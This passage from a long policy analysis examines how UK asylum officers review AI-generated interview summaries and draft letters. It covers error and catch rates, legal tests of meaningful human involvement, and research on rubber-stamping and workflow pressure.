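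Officers can read all the evidence without checking the draft against it. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that they have no duty to verify the tools' output against the source material. An officer could read a transcript, write the decision from the summary days later, and repeat an error that a direct comparison would have exposed, while still complying with the rule to read all the evidence.

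Claimants can't make up for a missed check. Turley wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion on whether the law requires more disclosure.

Policy search has even less protection. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the country policy team. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August, Turley had confirmed that the testing had ended. By then every officer could use the tool, and the case of the missing Moroccan note had just come to light. No public evidence connects that case to the end of testing. Still, wrong answers about country policy can affect many claimants from the same country, which is a good reason to keep testing.

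The department could resume evaluating the tool with little effort. Norris said the department logs every question officers ask the tool and that the logs can be audited. A specialist could draw 200 questions at random, compare each answer with the country note it relies on, and record false statements and omissions separately. If the department also recorded which answers officers pasted into letters, it could count the wrong answers that officers failed to catch.

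Norris also promised further evaluations of the summary tool "in due course". These will matter more if the department uses AI for more than summaries. In March, Norris told Parliament that an assistant for writing asylum letters was in development.

### The officers who do the checking

The best independent evidence about the people who review these drafts comes from the border inspectorate. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) covers work between June and December 2025. Inspectors examined 102 case files, surveyed officers and technical specialists, and visited several units. The summary tool was not yet in general use, so the inspection describes the office before the tool's general rollout.

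The Home Office's checkers score decisions from 1 to 5, and scores of 1 and 2 count as satisfactory. Each unit is supposed to reach 75% satisfactory. In the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated the following results from 3,040 sampled decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 1,630 | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | 1,224 | 40% |
| Unsatisfactory and wrong | 186 | 6% |

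The Home Office's own analysis found 62% satisfactory for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. No core unit was meeting the target. The department has since proposed calling many of the decisions in the middle row "correct decisions with errors". This would make 94% of decisions count as correct without any change in how officers work.

Even the 6% is uncertain. It includes decisions whose outcome was "probably wrong" and some that broke special policies, such as those on safeguarding. In a separate review in August and September 2025, the department's casework experts sampled 47 grants of asylum and concluded that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect. The sample was small and may not have been typical, but mistaken grants rarely come to light unless somebody looks for them.

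The checkers' own work was also weak. Technical specialists had screened the pilot's summaries, and when senior caseworkers reviewed the specialists' work on decisions, only 38% of the assessments were satisfactory. Some of the 91% of summaries they let through may therefore have contained errors, and some of the 9% they removed may have been good enough.

Decision quality had fallen before the AI pilots started. Units had met or narrowly missed the 75% target in 2019 and 2020, but the share of satisfactory decisions was down to 45% in the year to March 2024. It rose to 51% the following year. If the department only compared scores from before and after the summary tool arrived, it could credit the tool with an improvement that was already under way, or miss damage that the improvement offset. It would need a comparison group, as it had in the pilots.

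Staff turnover makes careful review harder. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 officers left, an annual rate of 42.2%. They had typically been in the job for about 11 months. The department had recruited more than 800 officers in 2023 without testing whether they had the skills the role requires. In the inspectorate's survey, 44% of officers said they had received no mentoring. In the emissions experiment, the hardest errors to catch were those that could be spotted only with knowledge of the rules, and many of these officers have had little time to learn the rules.

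Turnover also makes omissions harder to catch. An officer who conducted the interview may remember a threat that the summary omits, but if that officer leaves before deciding the claim, the successor has only the documents. Delay has a similar effect, because memories fade. Open Rights Group calculated that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29% since April 2026 compared with the same period a year earlier, while monthly decisions had fallen by about 42%. The 23 minutes saved per transcript had therefore not produced more decisions. The longer waits and fewer decisions could have many causes, so they do not show that the tool slowed anyone down.

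Officers work under heavy pressure to produce. In the survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said quality, and 11% said both. 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level. Senior managers told inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally, but in July 2025 the department raised its productivity targets without any matching change on quality, even though no core unit was meeting its quality target. If managers later treat the 23 minutes as spare capacity and raise targets again, officers will spend time on the next case that they could have used to check the summary.

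The same pressure can leave the file incomplete before any model processes it. The department expected officers to finish most asylum interviews in about two hours, and inspectors found cases in which officers asked claimants to keep their answers short or failed to explore important facts. The Home Office responded that it had allowed longer interviews since November 2024 and that the average had been two hours and one minute. If an officer cuts off a claimant's account of a threat, the missing details will be absent from both the transcript and an accurate summary, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

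Officers were also using AI outside the approved tools. Of the 252 who answered the question, 38% had used policy search and 15% had used other AI tools. Inspectors found evidence that some officers had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, and managers said they had dealt with these instances. An evaluation that covers only the approved tools will miss letters drafted this way, which will look like the officers' own work.

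### Which of the four rates the Home Office knows

Together, these records supply less than half of what the Home Office would need to judge whether its officers make the summary tool safe.

| Rate | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate (*e*) | 9% removed in the pilot; 15–22% failed live checks | Criteria differ, and neither figure counts only errors that could change a decision |
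| Catch rate (*c*) | None | Specialists removed the faulty summaries from the pilot |
| Spoil rate (*s*) | Similar decision quality in both pilot groups | Unpublished sample, too small to detect modest harm |
| Final error rate | 6% of decisions unsatisfactory and wrong | Mostly before live summaries, and not separated by AI use |

The gap in the second row matters a great deal. Suppose a third of the summaries that failed at first review contained an error that could change the outcome, making *e* about 7%. If officers caught 80% of these errors, about 1.5% of decisions would be wrong because of the summary. If they caught 20%, nearly 6% would be, about as many as the routine checks found wrong from all causes before the tool went live. Both results are consistent with everything the Home Office has published.

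### Software that checks a person's draft

The US Social Security Administration has used software to review drafts rather than write them. Its staff draft decisions on disability claims, and a program called Insight checks them for about 30 kinds of quality issue, such as contradictory statements. Staff can then investigate specific warnings instead of searching the whole letter for problems.

An asylum office could add a similar check to all drafts, whether written by a person or by AI. A program that compared every country note cited in a letter with the official list would have flagged the missing Moroccan note before the letter went out. But a program that works only from the letter can't detect that the letter omits a threat described in the interview. To find the omission, the program would need the transcript, and it could then make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary.

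If the office stored each warning and the officer's response, experts could also re-examine a sample and work out how often officers dismissed correct warnings. The office should also monitor drafts without warnings, because officers may assume these drafts are correct and stop reading them. To find out whether this was happening, the office could switch warnings off for a random share of drafts and compare the errors that officers find unaided in each group.

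## When does the law count a signature as a human decision?

When MPs asked about faulty asylum summaries, ministers replied that officers decide every claim. A lawyer would ask who is answerable for the signed letter and whether a person really made the decision in it. The first question is usually easy, because the authority is answerable. Courts and legislators have devised several tests for whether a person made the decision, and most offices would struggle to prove that they pass.

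Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that a British authority remains legally responsible for a decision when AI only assists the official. The authority is responsible for the whole text, including sentences that no employee wrote. The judge in the Moroccan case treated the missing country note as a serious irregularity, regardless of who or what had caused it.

A court can set aside a refusal without finding out how the mistake got in. This helps claimants, who can win without seeing the prompts or the logs, but it leaves the office without a diagnosis. If judges overturn ten letters for citing invented sources, the rulings won't show whether the office needs a better model or more time for its officers.

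### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Read literally, the word "solely" would let an authority avoid the article by having someone sign each decision.

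The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in a case about credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score could itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could be left without an explanation of her score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally could not.

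Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do with scores. A claimant using the same reasoning against a model that proposes "refuse" or "grant" would therefore ask how often officers follow its proposals. Most offices can get that figure from their logs, but a high figure can only count against the office, because it does not show that officers checked anything.

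To show that officers check the drafts, the office would need a catch rate from seeded errors or a comparison with decisions made without drafts. Few offices have either. Offices should not rely on the claimant's lack of evidence, because the Court also noted that whoever controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance with data protection principles. Fines can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

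How far the judgment reaches inside a single authority is less clear. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and an office that runs its own model could argue that no gap arises because it can explain the output itself. The judgment is even harder to apply to summaries, since they propose no outcome for the officer to follow.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The law doesn't define "meaningful", but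 a minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations listing cases in which human involvement does or does not count. These regulations could tighten the test or declare that a particular kind of sign-off is enough.

Since 5 February 2026, people subject to significant, solely automated decisions have had the right to receive information about those decisions, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq notes that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. An office therefore has a good reason to describe its officers' involvement as meaningful. Asylum seekers have an interest in disputing that description, but the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them that it used AI.

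The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. An authority may use such data in a significant, solely automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Nearly every asylum claim contains such data. If a court found that an officer had rubber-stamped a refusal, the Home Office might have to show that it was allowed to automate the decision.

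Offices still have only draft guidance on what "meaningful" requires. The ICO, the data protection regulator, published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) for consultation on 31 March and plans to follow it with a statutory code. In November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

Commentators broadly agree on the minimum requirements for human review. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's public-sector technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that review must be "more than a token gesture" and that reviewers must be competent.

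An agency can easily document some of this. Its delegation rules show that officers may change a draft, and its case-management system shows that they approved it before the letter went out. Training records give some evidence of competence. But all of these records could exist for an officer who never reads the drafts. To show that review is more than a token gesture, the agency needs evidence that officers find and correct material errors, which it normally doesn't have. The regulator's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

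### Austria's plan to do without the signature

Austria is considering a bill, known as 89/ME, that would let authorities issue some binding decisions without anyone reviewing the individual outcome, so there would be no officer's review to test. Authorities could use language models to issue these decisions. The bill would amend the General Administrative Procedure Act, which covers matters from building permits to social assistance unless a more specific law applies. Regulations would mostly determine which kinds of case qualify. Depending on the subject, a federal minister, a state government or the council of any of Austria's roughly 2,092 municipalities could make that choice.

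The draft addresses the risk of error with four safeguards: traceability, a testing phase, the ability to intervene and ongoing checks. An authority could also revoke a faulty decision on its own initiative for up to two months, in some cases by citing a systemic error. Supporters could fairly argue that many offices with human sign-off test less than this, and that an authority that finds a software fault can correct every affected decision at once.

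The digital rights group epicenter.works opposes the bill. It argues that parliament should decide what to automate, and it objects that the bill doesn't exclude asylum or social assistance and would give people only two weeks to challenge a decision that the authority could revoke for two months. Its main legal argument is that Austrian courts have long required an official to keep "decisive influence" over an automated decision for it to count as an act of the state. The courts developed this standard for programs that follow fixed rules, where the same input always gives the same output and an official can trace the result. According to epicenter.works, nobody has a workable account of what the standard means for a model whose output can't be fully explained.

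The objection is serious, because nobody has decisive influence over an individual letter that no official sees. But it applies equally to letters that officers sign unread. If officers read and change nothing, *c* and *s* are both zero and the final error rate equals *e*, as it would under full automation.

People can be better protected in one respect when a decision is openly automated. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises such decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Someone who receives a rubber-stamped decision may have to rebut the office's claim that an officer decided the case before they can use these rights.

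To show decisive influence, an authority would need records of who set the criteria and how an official could have changed the result in the particular case. Under the bill, it would have test results for the system, but most cases would involve no human examination to record. The proposal dates from March 2026 and drew 35 submissions in the official consultation. By September it had become a government bill, and the parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee was due to debate it in the autumn.

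### The tax officer who didn't read the letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled on a case in which an officer sent a computer-generated letter without reading it. The taxpayer, Pintarich, owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer typed some details into a template system, which produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had issued the letter in error, and waived only a very small part of the interest.

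All three appeal judges thought the taxpayer's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not reached a conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The letter was therefore not a decision, and the tax office was free to decide differently. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success.

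The third judge, Kerr, thought an authority should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. Nobody would say such an official had made no decision. Kerr also warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines take over part or all of the process. He doubted the majority's view that cases like this would be rare.

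If courts applied the majority's test to AI drafts, an authority could withdraw a favourable letter that nobody had thought about. A refused claimant could likewise argue that her application was still open because nobody had reached a conclusion on it. But the office would hold most of the evidence about what the officer was thinking. Her argument would fail if the officer had decided to refuse and then signed a letter that cited an invented source, because the officer would have reached a conclusion and only the reasons would be bad.

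The evidence in *Pintarich* suggests what records an office should keep. The judges relied on the officer's testimony, what he did afterwards and a case note from before the letter, which recorded that he was still considering the interest. Testimony is weak evidence in an office where each officer signs thousands of letters a year. A dated note of the officer's own view, written before the draft appears, is much better, but an office will have one only if its procedure requires it.

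Some Australian laws avoid the problem by providing that a computer's decision stands as the agency's own. The federal government has moved to regulate automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. That leaves them less time to reconstruct what an officer was thinking.

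### Duties to test the whole arrangement

The tests so far determine whether a person made a particular decision. Other duties concern what the authority knew about its tool and staff, which is closer to what an office needs to measure.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Authorities that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes tools that help authorities examine asylum applications or assess eligibility for public benefits. Some preparatory tasks are exempt, so lawyers will probably argue about whether summarizing an interview is one.

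These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An office will be able to produce most of the evidence of compliance, such as manuals, training certificates and an override button. But officers can know about automation bias and still accept wrong drafts, so an office could hold a certificate for every officer and have a catch rate of 20%.

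An older duty in English law requires an authority to take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer the legal question in front of it, and judges could apply that duty to AI now. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside abandoned its predecessor's plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with the plan, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils for the grammar schools. Lord Diplock held that the minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

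Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's inquiries should include whether the system is suitable and reliable. But a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about reliability becomes more central to a rational decision as the authority relies more on the tool.

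In March 2026, lawyers advising the campaign group Open Rights Group applied the duty to the Home Office's asylum tools. Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, concludes that the department has a heightened duty to examine the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and the alternatives. It adds that an officer who relies on a summary instead of the full record may unlawfully overlook relevant evidence. The lawyers also think claimants have a right to know about the AI and see its output.

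The opinion states that rubber-stamping is not enough for human control. The lawyers found no clear guidance telling officers to consider all the source material, and were not satisfied that technical measures and audits ensured that officers did so. Their point about guidance is weaker, because the opinion itself quotes a Home Office reply that mentions a requirement to review the full transcript. Their point about audits still stands, because nothing the Home Office has published shows whether officers follow that requirement.

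The opinion is advice to one side, and a court might be easier to satisfy. The department has pilot results and live checks for its summary tool, and a judge might accept them if the only question were whether a reasonable authority could have been content with them. For policy search, the department has published little more than users' opinions. The lack of a catch rate would matter only if a judge accepted that officers' checking is part of what makes the tool reliable. It seems to be, since the department relies on officers to catch the tool's mistakes.

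American scholars have made the most direct legal case for measurement. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away important interests, including many welfare benefits, without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk that the procedure will wrongly deprive them of it, the value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that this test already implies a duty to evaluate, since nobody can weigh a risk of error without knowing its size. In their view, an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process and is probably also acting in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which is a ground for American courts to strike down its decisions.

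They cite a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 people of benefit fraud and was wrong in 93% of cases. But they also report that in 2023 nearly half of food-assistance denials were improper or came without adequate notice, so the usual process is not a safe default either. An agency has to find out which arrangement leads to fewer wrongful denials. Ho and colleagues respond to the objection that such evaluation is impractical by noting that the US tax agency has long evaluated its telephone help line, including the automated parts.

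A good average would not prove that an officer read a particular claimant's file. Under *Mathews*, the government can also object to the cost. And this is a scholarly argument about what courts should require, so an agency can't assume that a judge will adopt it. Still, to meet that requirement, an agency would need the evidence that matters most here, which is how often people and software together reach the wrong result. Few agencies have this evidence. When Ho and colleagues audited state benefits chatbots, they found that rigorous evaluation was "sorely lacking".

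### Can a machine's reasons be the officer's own?

Many authorities must also give reasons, so that people can understand a decision and challenge it. Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that agencies using AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI sometimes makes this harder. Cofone's examples include the Dutch childcare benefits algorithm.

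A sensible test of whether a signature counts as a human decision is whether the officer considered the reasons, believed that the file supported them, and would have looked at the decision again if one of them had turned out to be false. A machine-written letter can pass this test, since it can't matter much who typed the words. Officials have always signed letters that colleagues drafted or that came from a template, and nobody thinks that makes the reasons invalid.

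It fails when the model supplies a ground that the officer never considered. Suppose the permit officer refuses an application because the physiotherapist's report is three years old, and asks a model to write the letter. The letter doesn't mention the report's age and says instead that the applicant can walk 400 metres, which played no part in the officer's decision. She appeals and proves that the distance is 40 metres, but may still lose because the report is too old.

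The case is harder when an officer has no view until reading the draft and then finds it convincing. It seems fair to call the reasons the officer's own if the officer then checks each ground against the file, but without that check the officer has only agreed with a well-written text.

To help separate these cases, the officer could write a short note before opening the draft, listing the likely outcome and the main grounds, with the page of the file that supports each ground. Anyone reviewing the case can then compare the note with the letter to see which grounds first appeared in the draft, since the officer most needs to check those. The office could also plant an extra ground in some drafts and count how often officers remove it.

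The officer has to write the note from the file itself. An officer who has read only an AI summary can write a sincere note, but it will repeat the summary's omissions, and comparing it with the letter won't reveal them.

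## Is rubber-stamping a fault of the model, the officer or the workflow?

An officer with eighty files to clear by Friday is unlikely to write a note on each one before opening the draft. If that officer signs everything unread and one letter cites an invented source, a manager could blame the model for inventing it, the officer for missing it, or the office for assigning so many files. Many researchers who study human review would blame the office's workflow, and they think neither a more accurate model nor a sterner warning to staff would reliably fix the problem.

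### The argument for blaming the workflow

Reynolds points out that a benchmark score records only the model's answers. An officer's failure to check happens later, during review, so it can't show up in the score.

A competent reviewer will tend to approve nearly everything when there are many drafts, few of them are wrong, checking takes a long time and managers count output. Some of the best evidence from real officials comes from patent offices. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A promotion may change more than the time allowance, but these were the same people, so it's hard to attribute the change to their character.

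In Naito's formula for the limit, the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time available. If each draft takes 20 minutes to check, even the most conscientious officer can properly check at most 21 in a seven-hour day.

Checking may weaken well before an office reaches that limit. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team with a queue of work, in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. As the queue grows, a reviewer who wants to minimise total delay and rework lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked, and also spends less time on high-risk ones.

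If this is right, the office has to change which cases go to a person for a proper check, and what information, time and authority that person has. An hour per file does little for an officer who can't find the relevant page of the transcript, or who needs a manager's permission to change the outcome.

### The cost of finding one error

Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes and always reveals any error. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the officer has to check ten drafts on average to find one error, which takes 200 minutes. If a better model lowers the error rate to 2%, the officer has to check fifty drafts on average, which takes 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

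Whether that is worth doing depends on who loses time when a decision is wrong. If a wrong refusal takes the office and the claimant 40 hours of appeals and rework, full checking saves time overall at either error rate. But the officer who signed it may lose only an hour, and only if the case comes back. For the officer, saving those 60 minutes isn't worth 200 minutes of checking, let alone 1,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem among programmers who approve AI-written code, and calls shallow review "the rational response" even for people who mean to be careful.

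Rewarding officers for accuracy gives them little reason to check drafts when the model is rarely wrong. An officer who signs every draft from a model with a 2% error rate is right 98% of the time, so perfect checking adds only two percentage points. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the minimum needed is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so it is five times as high at 2% as at 10%.

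Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They found that a manager facing this problem might rationally accept the AI's occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the office plants, so it doesn't shrink as the model improves. However, most officials aren't paid by the case, and one officer sees too few planted errors for a fair individual bonus, so an office would probably have to reward teams. The proof also assumes that people weigh only pay against effort, but plenty of officers check because they think it is their job.

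### When a better model leads to more wrong decisions

If the new model's drafts are wrong less often than the office's signed decisions used to be, the office will make errors less often even if officers stop checking altogether. The danger is that officers will overestimate how much the model has improved and check too little.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, analyses a checker who is more likely to find an error the longer they look, with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that gets through. Checking then stops being worthwhile when the draft error rate falls below

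5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

This table applies Lijo's formulas to four invented cases.

| Model | Drafts wrong | Officer's estimate | Checking time per draft | Signed decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| Better model, judged correctly | 5% | 5% | 9 minutes | 0.85% |
| Better model, overrated | 5% | 0.5% | None | 5% |
| Far better model, judged correctly | 0.5% | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

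An officer who correctly judges how accurate the better model is spends less time checking each draft. This saves the office three minutes a draft, but it signs as many wrong decisions as before because the reduced checking offsets the model's fewer errors. Wrong decisions fall only when the model is good enough to leave unchecked. An officer who overrates the better model stops checking too soon, and the office signs nearly six times as many wrong decisions as it did with the older model.

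The exact cancellation depends on how Lijo assumes people find errors, but the harm from overrating the AI does not. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar result with a different model. When workers judge the AI's ability accurately, joint performance improves as the AI improves. When they overestimate it, a more capable AI can make joint performance worse over some range, and when they underestimate it, joint performance improves more slowly.

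Lijo's calculation also assumes that the officer counts all the time lost to a wrong decision. If the officer counts only 60 minutes of it, the threshold rises to 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%. That officer would sign all four models' drafts unread, even knowing exactly how often each model is wrong.

Experimental results differ on how much this matters. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. The recruiters knew how good their AI was. Those with better AI made less effort, followed its recommendations more often and were less accurate than those with worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

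*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a much weaker effect among online participants who judged whether statements were true. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on their accuracy. A larger problem was that they trusted their own judgement too much and ignored good predictions. An officer's work is probably closer to that of the recruiters, who had to open the information in each application before they could judge it. Neither experiment involved checking a decision letter against a file.

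### Who holds this view

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued early and thoroughly against relying on the person who signs the decision. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do any of these jobs. Worse, the policies made flawed systems look safe and shifted blame from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who had to use it.

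Green would require an agency to publish a written justification before it adopts an algorithm. The justification would include experiments, run first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system, showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments publish a report and the council votes after a public meeting.

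Green is more pessimistic than most supporters of the workflow view, who think officers could check well under better conditions. Green argues that governments adopt algorithms because they outperform people, then ask the same people to spot the algorithms' mistakes, and that training and design can't fully solve this problem. The argument was about predictive scores, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. It applies less to false statements in a draft letter, since an officer can look up a citation without being better than the model at writing letters, and more to a draft that proposes a judgement about whether a claimant is credible.

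*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why the officer so often gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, a person with little control can take the blame for a failure, which protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them.

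The operators did make a mistake, and so does an officer who signs a false summary. But when a summary has no references to the transcript, as in the Home Office pilot, someone other than the officer has made the mistake harder to see.

More recent authors have applied the argument to offices that use AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets in public agencies make it reasonable for officials to rely on the machine, and tells policymakers to "design for judgment, not just for review". Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that dependence becomes rational when approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. Niu proposes "auditable friction", which means deliberately slowing approval at certain points and keeping a record that others can inspect.

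The claim that rubber-stamping is a fault in how cases are escalated is an inference from these works. The closest any of them comes to it is a chapter heading in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* about "risk-based human escalation". The inference is reasonable. If officers can't properly check every draft, somebody has to choose which ones they check, and an office that gives every draft the same seven minutes leaves that choice to each officer at the end of a long day. But escalation is only part of the workflow, and choosing the right cases won't help much if managers raise the target whenever officers save time.

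### When there are too few people

A US official has said that staffing is the limit on human review. At a technology summit on 21 October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" and said, "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

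Rojas was speaking about IT and network security, not decisions about benefits. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency had good risk management and had analysed its networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop.

One security official's opinion is evidence that staff cuts can make a promise of human review hard to keep, though it doesn't show that benefits officers are too busy to read their files. This matters for the remedy, because an agency that can't hire officers or reduce the number of drafts can't check every draft properly, even if its policy requires it.

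### Careless officers

Some officers would fail to read the file under any conditions. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the technology had not failed. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but notes that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time, and that the department's leaders had chosen to use it anyway.

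The Detroit case is a problem for the workflow view as well as for the chief, because rare errors can't explain why nobody checked. If a check took 20 minutes and 96% of matches were wrong, an investigator would find an error about every 21 minutes, so checking would be well worth the effort. So the investigators were careless, didn't know how bad the system was, or were under some other pressure.

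Green would not excuse front-line staff completely. Their responsibility should depend on whether the tool was suitable and whether anyone could reasonably expect them to catch its mistakes. By that standard, an officer is negligent if they sign letters unread despite having only ten files a day, a link to every source and a manager who welcomes corrections.

### Models that need less review

Another objection is that the problem is shrinking. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, which used GPT-4o, the best arrangement let the model decide the cases on which it was confident and gave people the rest. In a version of the paper revised in August 2026, the researchers estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at that time. The best arrangement still sent a substantial share of cases to people, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the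 model. On a task like that, an office would gain almost nothing by improving its reviewers.

Even under Green's framework, an algorithm would decide mostly or entirely alone where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make decisions worse. A parking permit that depends on one measured distance comes close to meeting these conditions. An asylum claim does not, because an officer can check whether a statement is true against a database, but no database records whether a claimant's fear is well founded.

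An office would also have to show that its own model is good enough. Lijo calculates that it has to audit about 350 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong. Naito adds that where mistakes do severe harm, the number of people harmed matters as well as the error rate. If the error rate halves while the number of decisions triples, 50% more people get a wrong decision. This applies best where anyone can send in more AI-written applications, as with patents, and less to asylum, where giving officers a faster drafting tool doesn't increase the number of claims.

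If a model passes such an audit, signing its drafts unread will cause few wrong decisions. But the office would still be misleading people by telling them that an officer had considered their case.

### Models that flag doubtful drafts

A benchmark could measure whether the model's output gives the officer a reason to check a draft, though not whether the officer checks it. Testers could have the model attach to each draft a probability that it is correct, then see whether the drafts rated at 90% are right 90% of the time, a property called calibration. They could also count how often the model flags for help the cases it would otherwise get wrong.

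This could make a large difference to the officer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the model flags 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. A full check again takes 20 minutes.

| | Drafts | Wrong drafts | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 1,000 | 50 | 400 minutes |
| Flagged drafts | 100 | 40 | 50 minutes |
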